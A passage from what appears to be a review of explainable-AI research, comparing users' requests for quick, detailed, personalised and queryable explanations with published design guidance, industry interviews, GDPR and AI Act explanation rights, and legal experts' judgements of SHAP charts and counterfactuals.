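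Cognitive forcing does little for the applicant, because the bank has already decided. It could help the loan officer who reviews the AI's advice, but the rule doesn't settle when to use it. The stakes are high enough to justify an independent decision on every application, though an officer who handles dozens a day has little time to make them. The bank could require an independent decision when the AI's confidence is low and for a random sample of other cases, since its confidence can be high even when the applicant's record is outdated.

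The officer might also get used to the procedure and enter a token first answer just to see the AI's advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly evaluated cognitive forcing in single sessions, so a bank would have to check after several months whether officers still caught the AI's mistakes.

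## How users' requests compare with published design guidance

Designers who must choose between requirements can also consult published guidance on what makes a good explanation. Much of this guidance matches what users ask for, but it is based on very different kinds of evidence, and little of it started from users' requests.

### The main sources of guidance

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to each other. Miller concludes that good explanations are contrastive, because people who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Good explanations are also selective, since people pick one or two causes out of many, and social, since the explainer considers what the listener already knows.

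If the diabetes user expected an average result of 12%, then on Miller's account "Why is my risk 31%?" means "Why 31% and not 12%?", and a good answer might mention only weight and smoking. Miller also found that people get more from causes than from probabilities. This is harder to apply to a predictive model, because the attribution shows only how the model used the figure for weight. It doesn't support the statement "Your weight is causing your high risk", even though that sounds like a good everyday explanation.

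*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) includes three principles, developed by Todd Kulesza and colleagues through building and testing software, that apply to any explanation interface: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the model, and complete if it covers everything the model does. "Your weight raises your estimate the most" is sound but incomplete. A list that covers all four inputs but swaps the shares for weight and smoking is unsound.

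The researchers built a program that sorted messages into folders, explained its choices and let users correct them. In a test with 77 people, participants with explanations understood the program 52% better than those who used a version without them. The program's model was simple enough to explain almost in full. Explanations of more complicated models have to leave a lot out, and the principles don't specify what. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), offers some guidance. It found that completeness did more than soundness to improve people's understanding of a music recommender, but that people lost trust in badly oversimplified explanations.

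Laato, Tiainen and colleagues reviewed 25 empirical studies in *How to explain AI systems to end users* (2022) and compiled 16 recommendations. These include providing explanations on demand, personalising them, making them easy to find, correcting misconceptions, and stating how uncertain a decision is. They describe strengthening users' curiosity as the most frequently mentioned recommendation, but their table lists only two studies for it. Seven studies support the advice that no single solution fits every context.

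Cappuccio and colleagues also reviewed design guidelines and built an online platform, HERMES, to help designers apply what they found. They consider it fundamental that an explanation interface is interactive and adapts to different kinds of users. They argue for adaptation because there is no typical user and one person's needs can change over time.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) turns guidance into a form that a buyer or developer can fill in for a particular system. The form covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to ensure this. It also covers whether users can learn how the system works and how well it works, and whether explanations are interactive, can be customised and include the system's confidence. Finally, it lists the questions the system can answer, such as "why?", "what if?" and "how to still be?".

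The scoresheet records whether a feature exists, but not whether people can use it. For example, the three-layer diabetes explanation would get a tick for "how well does it work?" even though the people who need its warning about steroid tablets may never see it, because it is in the third layer.

### Agreement on the four requests

| Request | Guidance | Users | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
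| Quick | Select a few causes (Miller); don't overwhelm (Kulesza); explain on demand (Laato and colleagues) | Want a short text first, and sometimes no explanation | Yes |
| Detailed | Be complete (Kulesza); give access to source data when stakes are high (Laato and colleagues) | Often say they want many details, but may need only a few missing facts | In principle, but guidance rarely specifies how much detail |
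| Personalised | Take account of what the listener knows (Miller); adapt to different users (Cappuccio and colleagues) | Want explanations about their own data and control over the format | Partly, because the word has two meanings |
| Queryable | Treat explanation as a conversation (Miller); support many types of question (Winikoff and colleagues) | Want to ask follow-up questions | Yes, except perhaps on "why not?" |

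The agreement between design guidance and users' requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because some guidance summarises those requests. The advice to explain on demand draws on five studies, including Chazette and Schneider's survey, in which two-thirds of respondents asked for explanations on demand. The survey also supports the advice to personalise. A designer who finds that this guidance matches what users say may therefore be counting the same answers twice.

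The guidance also conflicts over whether explanations should be quick or detailed. Miller favours selective explanations and Kulesza complete ones, and a single text cannot be both. Laato and colleagues found that the right balance depends partly on the reader. Studies of medical professionals recommended explanations that were as complete as possible, with the training data and other sources available on request. In studies of whether people considered automated decisions fair, conciseness and clarity seemed to matter more than completeness. A patient and a doctor who both ask for "enough detail" about the 31% may therefore need different explanations.

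Most of the guidance on personalisation is about fitting the explanation to the reader's knowledge. It is little help to a user who wants to compare this year's estimate with last year's.

The IEEE P7001 standard, which sets transparency requirements for autonomous systems, ranks these features on a scale from 0 to 5 for what end users receive. According to Winikoff and colleagues, level 1 requires general information, level 2 an interactive version of it, level 3 answers to "why?", level 4 answers to "what if?", and level 5 continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

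Users do not necessarily understand more at a higher level. Adjustable inputs, which let users ask "what if?", improved test scores in the experiment with the university-admissions algorithm, but the evidence for automatic adaptation comes from a few small trials. A developer who aims for level 5 may spend the most effort on the feature with the least evidence behind it.

### "Why not?" and the wording of contrast

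In Miller's account, contrast is central to explanation, but respondents to the stress-app survey wanted "why not?" least of the four questions. In the survey, this question meant "why did I not get another prediction?" Since the app had only two possible results, stressed and not stressed, the answer would give the same information as the answer to "why am I stressed?", and respondents may have seen no reason to ask both.

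The question also named no specific alternative, only "another prediction". People usually wonder about something more particular, such as why their risk is high even though they exercise, or why the bank refused them even though it lent to a colleague. Winikoff and colleagues point out that the "rather than" part of a contrastive question is sometimes implicit, so a person who asks only "why?" may already have an alternative in mind.

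Other answers in the same survey fit this reading. Respondents were interested in what would change the prediction and liked comparisons with the average, and both involve a contrast. In two studies that Laato and colleagues reviewed, people judged sensitivity-based explanations the fairest. These explanations also present a contrast, in the form of a fact about the applicant, by describing how far an input would have to change to alter the decision.

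Wording may be only part of the reason. Respondents saw mock-ups rather than predictions about themselves, so they had no result to be surprised by. Laato and colleagues advise explaining unfavourable decisions because people are likely to want an explanation when they disagree with a system, and they cite a study of a tutoring system in support. Some respondents may also not care about a result they did not get.

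An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people real predictions, some of them unexpected. Half the participants could rate their interest in asking "Why did I not get another result?" and the other half in asking "Why did the app say I was stressed when I felt relaxed?" If interest rose only with the second wording, the survey would not be evidence against Miller.

Designers can put the contrast into the answer to "why?" without waiting for the result. The sentence "Your estimate is 19 points above average, mostly because of your weight" includes the contrast without needing a separate button. But the average may be the wrong comparison. A user whose estimate was 28% last year probably wants to know why it rose by three points, and a comparison with the 12% average would not explain the rise.

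### Similar cases and fairness

Design guidance also seems to conflict with users' views on explanations that use similar cases. Participants in the *EUCA* interviews thought comparing cases was close to how people make decisions. But Laato and colleagues recommend general explanations over ones that refer to a single past event, and they report two studies in which people considered case-based explanations the least fair.

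The details narrow the disagreement. People in one of the fairness studies objected that they saw too few cases, that the cases did not show how the system had reached its conclusion, and that no two cases may ever be identical. *EUCA*'s participants had a related concern and wanted to compare the cases' features side by side. If a diabetes tool displays "A 55-year-old smoker like you developed diabetes", the reader has little to check. A table of 50 similar people would address some of these objections, although a loan applicant might still resent a refusal based on what other borrowers did.

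The fairness studies also found a limit to what any explanation can achieve. People who thought a task was fundamentally unsuitable for an algorithm did not consider the system fair, however much the researchers improved the model. Several people who voted against the Austrian job-seeker system might have reacted the same way. Most guidance assumes that an organisation will use the system, but some users first want to know why it should be used.

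### Accuracy, speed, data and privacy

Users and design researchers can mean different things by "accuracy". Respondents to the healthcare-review survey who named inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the system were worried about wrong results, whereas Kulesza's soundness principle concerns whether an explanation correctly describes the model. A sound explanation of an unreliable diabetes model would satisfy that principle but leave the user with a bad estimate.

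An interface can show how often predictions have been right, though it can't make them more accurate. Laato and colleagues recommend communicating uncertainty, because users who expect too much of a system may lose trust in it, and the scoresheet has an entry for performance and limitations. Both include less on how to present this information. Participants in the diabetes-interface study found accuracy figures hard to interpret, and hospital planners misread uncertainty bands. A developer could therefore follow the guidance and still give users a false idea of how reliable the system is.

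Guidance also covers data quality. Winikoff and colleagues suggest reporting where the training data came from, how developers checked its quality, which groups it covers and what assumptions it involves. For example, a model trained on photographs of faces from one country may not suit a country with a different population.

Published guidance gives less attention to what happens to users' own data. People in several studies asked who could see their information and what the system did with it, but none of the 16 recommendations in Laato and colleagues' review deals with this directly. The review recommends giving users access to source data for high-stakes decisions, which could expose sensitive information about the people in the records. However, *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) describes an earlier framework that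 lists privacy awareness among the design goals for novice users.

Speed is the clearest gap between what users ask for and what the guidance covers. The scoresheet has no entry for how long an answer takes to arrive or to read, so a system could meet every criterion and still take half an hour of the user's time. Guidance on explanations mostly leaves response times to general research on interface design. But users judge the product as a whole, so a 30-second wait for the chatbot to answer is likely to affect their opinion of it.

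### What staff at financial companies added

In *Identifying XAI User Needs* (2024), Kim, Maathuis and colleagues compared research with practice directly. In November 2023, they searched five databases and selected 73 papers that had tested an AI system's explanations with people. They recorded every property the papers measured and arrived at 30 components of a meaningful explanation. Eleven concern the explanation itself, such as whether it is compact, correct or easy to understand. Seventeen concern its effect on how people see and work with the AI, such as whether they trust it and feel confident in their decisions. The last two are better performance on the task and new insights.

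The researchers then studied two systems already in use. Company A's system estimated whether the company should approve a business's request for credit and displayed the three factors that contributed most. Company B's system scored insurance claims for fraud risk and displayed the top five factors. In both cases, an employee without technical training made the final decision.

The researchers interviewed five people about each system, without showing them the 30 components. This avoided the problem with explanation cards and question banks, where people tend to choose from what they see. They then looked for important, recurring needs that were not prominent in the literature, and reported three.

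Interviewees at both companies wanted explanations to be actionable, meaning that they should point to a next step. An engineer at Company B said that investigators understood why the model had flagged a claim but responded, "okay, but what do you want me to do with this?" Only one of the 73 papers measured actionability.

The fraud system gave investigators a list of separate factors, but interviewees wanted a coherent narrative of how these fitted together. For example, if a system listed a recently purchased policy, a high repair bill and a garage that appears in other claims, an investigator would want to know whether these suggest a staged accident. None of the papers mentioned this need. The interviewees at Company A didn't mention it either, probably because checking a credit request is more like going through a list of conditions.

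**Context.** Staff at both companies treated the system's output as a starting point and added their own information. For example, a former risk underwriter supplemented the data and bank statements with qualitative information.

The study has less evidence from users themselves than the term "user needs" implies. The interviewees at Company A included users, developers and managers, but those at Company B were developers and consultants speaking for their customers. All the evidence for narratives was therefore second-hand. The researchers also chose the three themes by their own judgement of importance and set out to find needs that the literature had overlooked, so the study was bound to emphasise gaps.

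Kim and colleagues deliberately did not try to identify which of the 30 components users consider unimportant, because a person who doesn't mention something in an open conversation may still care about it. For example, an underwriter may think it too obvious to mention that an explanation should be correct.

Researchers also paid more attention to actionability than the count of one in 73 suggests, because the count covers only what they measured and leaves out what they recommended. "Be actionable" is another of Kulesza's principles, and Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly so that people could act on them. Researchers probably told designers to make explanations actionable but rarely tested whether users could act on them.

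Giving users the narrative they ask for could make an explanation less faithful to the model. For example, a fraud model may have added up three risk factors without representing a staged accident. If a language model turned those factors into a story about one, investigators might find the explanation more useful and convincing, but the story would be a new hypothesis, not an account of what the fraud model did. An interface could separate the two by listing the factors first and then presenting the story as "One possible scenario to check". Someone would still have to test whether investigators notice the difference.

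### What the law requires

European data protection law sets requirements for the form and content of explanations. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to give people information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a loan refusal. Where the law permits such a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

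Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, adds a right to an explanation of the decision. Because the right appears there and not in the articles, scholars have long disputed whether it is binding. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, argue that people can't effectively contest a decision without some understanding of it. They also report that European data protection authorities recommend, as good practice, that organisations tell people which categories of data they used and why these are relevant, how they built any profile of the person, and how they used that profile for the decision.

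These recommendations resemble users' requests for detail, while Article 12 resembles their request for simplicity. A bank that wrote a page on each point would satisfy the recommendations but probably not Article 12. The GDPR also gives trade secrets some protection, so an organisation need not publish its whole model, but it can't cite secrecy to refuse all information.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the organisation that made a decision about them for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision relies on one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set the price of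 their health insurance. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. Someone who uses the diabetes tool at home has no decision to challenge, but would have one if a health insurer used the 31% to raise their premium.

It is unclear when people can rely on this right. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems, including those that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendment does not address keep their dates. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026, but it depends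 on a classification that does not take effect until December 2027.

The same amendment limits the Act's effect on older systems. If a bank puts a scoring system into service before the postponed date, the rules for high-risk systems apply only once the bank significantly changes the system's design. Some applicants may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for much longer.

### Legal experts judge four explanations

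State and colleagues asked experts in law and AI whether common explanation methods meet the GDPR's requirements. They contacted about 30 experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The participants took the role of a bank's legal consultant and judged explanations for customers whom a model had refused credit.

Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's overall behaviour and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of if-then rules. One rule gave the reason for the refusal, and the other described a case the bank would have approved. Each expert judged the explanations for two customers, one the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one it had misclassified.

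The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They considered the overall chart the least helpful because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert suspected it would mislead people into thinking that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve their chances. The experts disagreed about the individual SHAP chart, which one called "too difficult for me". Their judgements were much the same whether or not the model had been right about the customer. One expert reasoned that customers need the same information about how the model works in either case.

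Experts disagreed about the counterfactuals. They liked that customers could check their data and see what to improve before applying again. But one said this seemed "great to make a customer happy" but did not help to assess the risk of discrimination. Another did not consider counterfactuals to be explanations if customers can't act on them.

Their comments distinguish two kinds of action that "actionable" can refer to. A customer who wants a loan next year can act on the advice to borrow a smaller amount, but one who wants to contest this year's refusal needs to know whether the bank used a wrong figure, or an input it had no good reason to use. Several experts therefore wanted a justification, meaning the reasons the decision was lawful and appropriate. SHAP can show that the length of a customer's employment lowered their score, but the bank has to explain why it may count that against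 them.

The experts' suggestions on presentation were close to what users ask for. They recommended plain language, text alongside charts, less mathematics, and a combination of general and individual information. One argued for layered explanations with a link to more information, while another warned of "consumer fatigue". Interviewees disagreed about whether explanations create a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's, though the questionnaire had shown no such concern.

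The study is limited because the experts were guessing what an average customer would understand, and one doubted that such a person exists. There were nine participants, and only four of them saw the if-then rules, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. The explanations were close to the software's standard output with a short description added, and a well-written version of the same SHAP values might have done much better. State and colleagues don't conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. They argue that compliance depends on whether an explanation helps people exercise their rights.

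### How much of the guidance comes from users

Cappuccio and colleagues cite several papers that criticise the field for relying on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Counts of user studies partly support this criticism. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey which found that only 21% of methods for producing counterfactuals had been tested with people, and a 2023 survey which found the same for 20% of XAI methods in general. Both surveys predate the recent growth in chatbots, so the share may have changed.

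Nguyen and colleagues found a much higher figure in their survey of explanation interfaces, where researchers involved people in evaluating the system in 45 of 53 papers (84.9%). But the survey only included papers with at least one user study, so this can't be a rate for the whole field. More usefully, the survey shows that only 15 papers (28.3%) involved people in the analysis stage, when designers find out who the users are and what they need. Nine (17%) involved people in both analysis and evaluation. Researchers who test only a finished design can learn whether people prefer it to another version, but may never find out that users wanted a different kind of explanation.

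These figures describe individual methods and interfaces, and the evidence behind the guidance also varies. Miller's principles rest on a large body of research with people, but few of those people were reading a model's prediction. Kulesza's group tested their principles with users, but their program applied several at once, so it's unclear how much each one contributed to the gain in understanding.

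All 25 studies in Laato and colleagues' review had human participants, but not all of its 16 recommendations come from test results. Some were only implicit in the studies, and six rest on a single study each. One of these six is to explain AI with metaphors, though the reviewers warn that metaphors can give users a mistaken idea of how the system works. The literature search dates from October 2020. The reviewers advise designers to measure each recommendation's effect on their own users rather than trust it blindly.

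Old evidence is a particular problem for follow-up questions. Nguyen and colleagues surveyed papers only up to May 2022, before chatbots built on large language models became common. They classified 46 of the papers as including an interface design. Of these interfaces, 24 were interactive, mostly through buttons and menus, and only two let people hold a conversation with the system.
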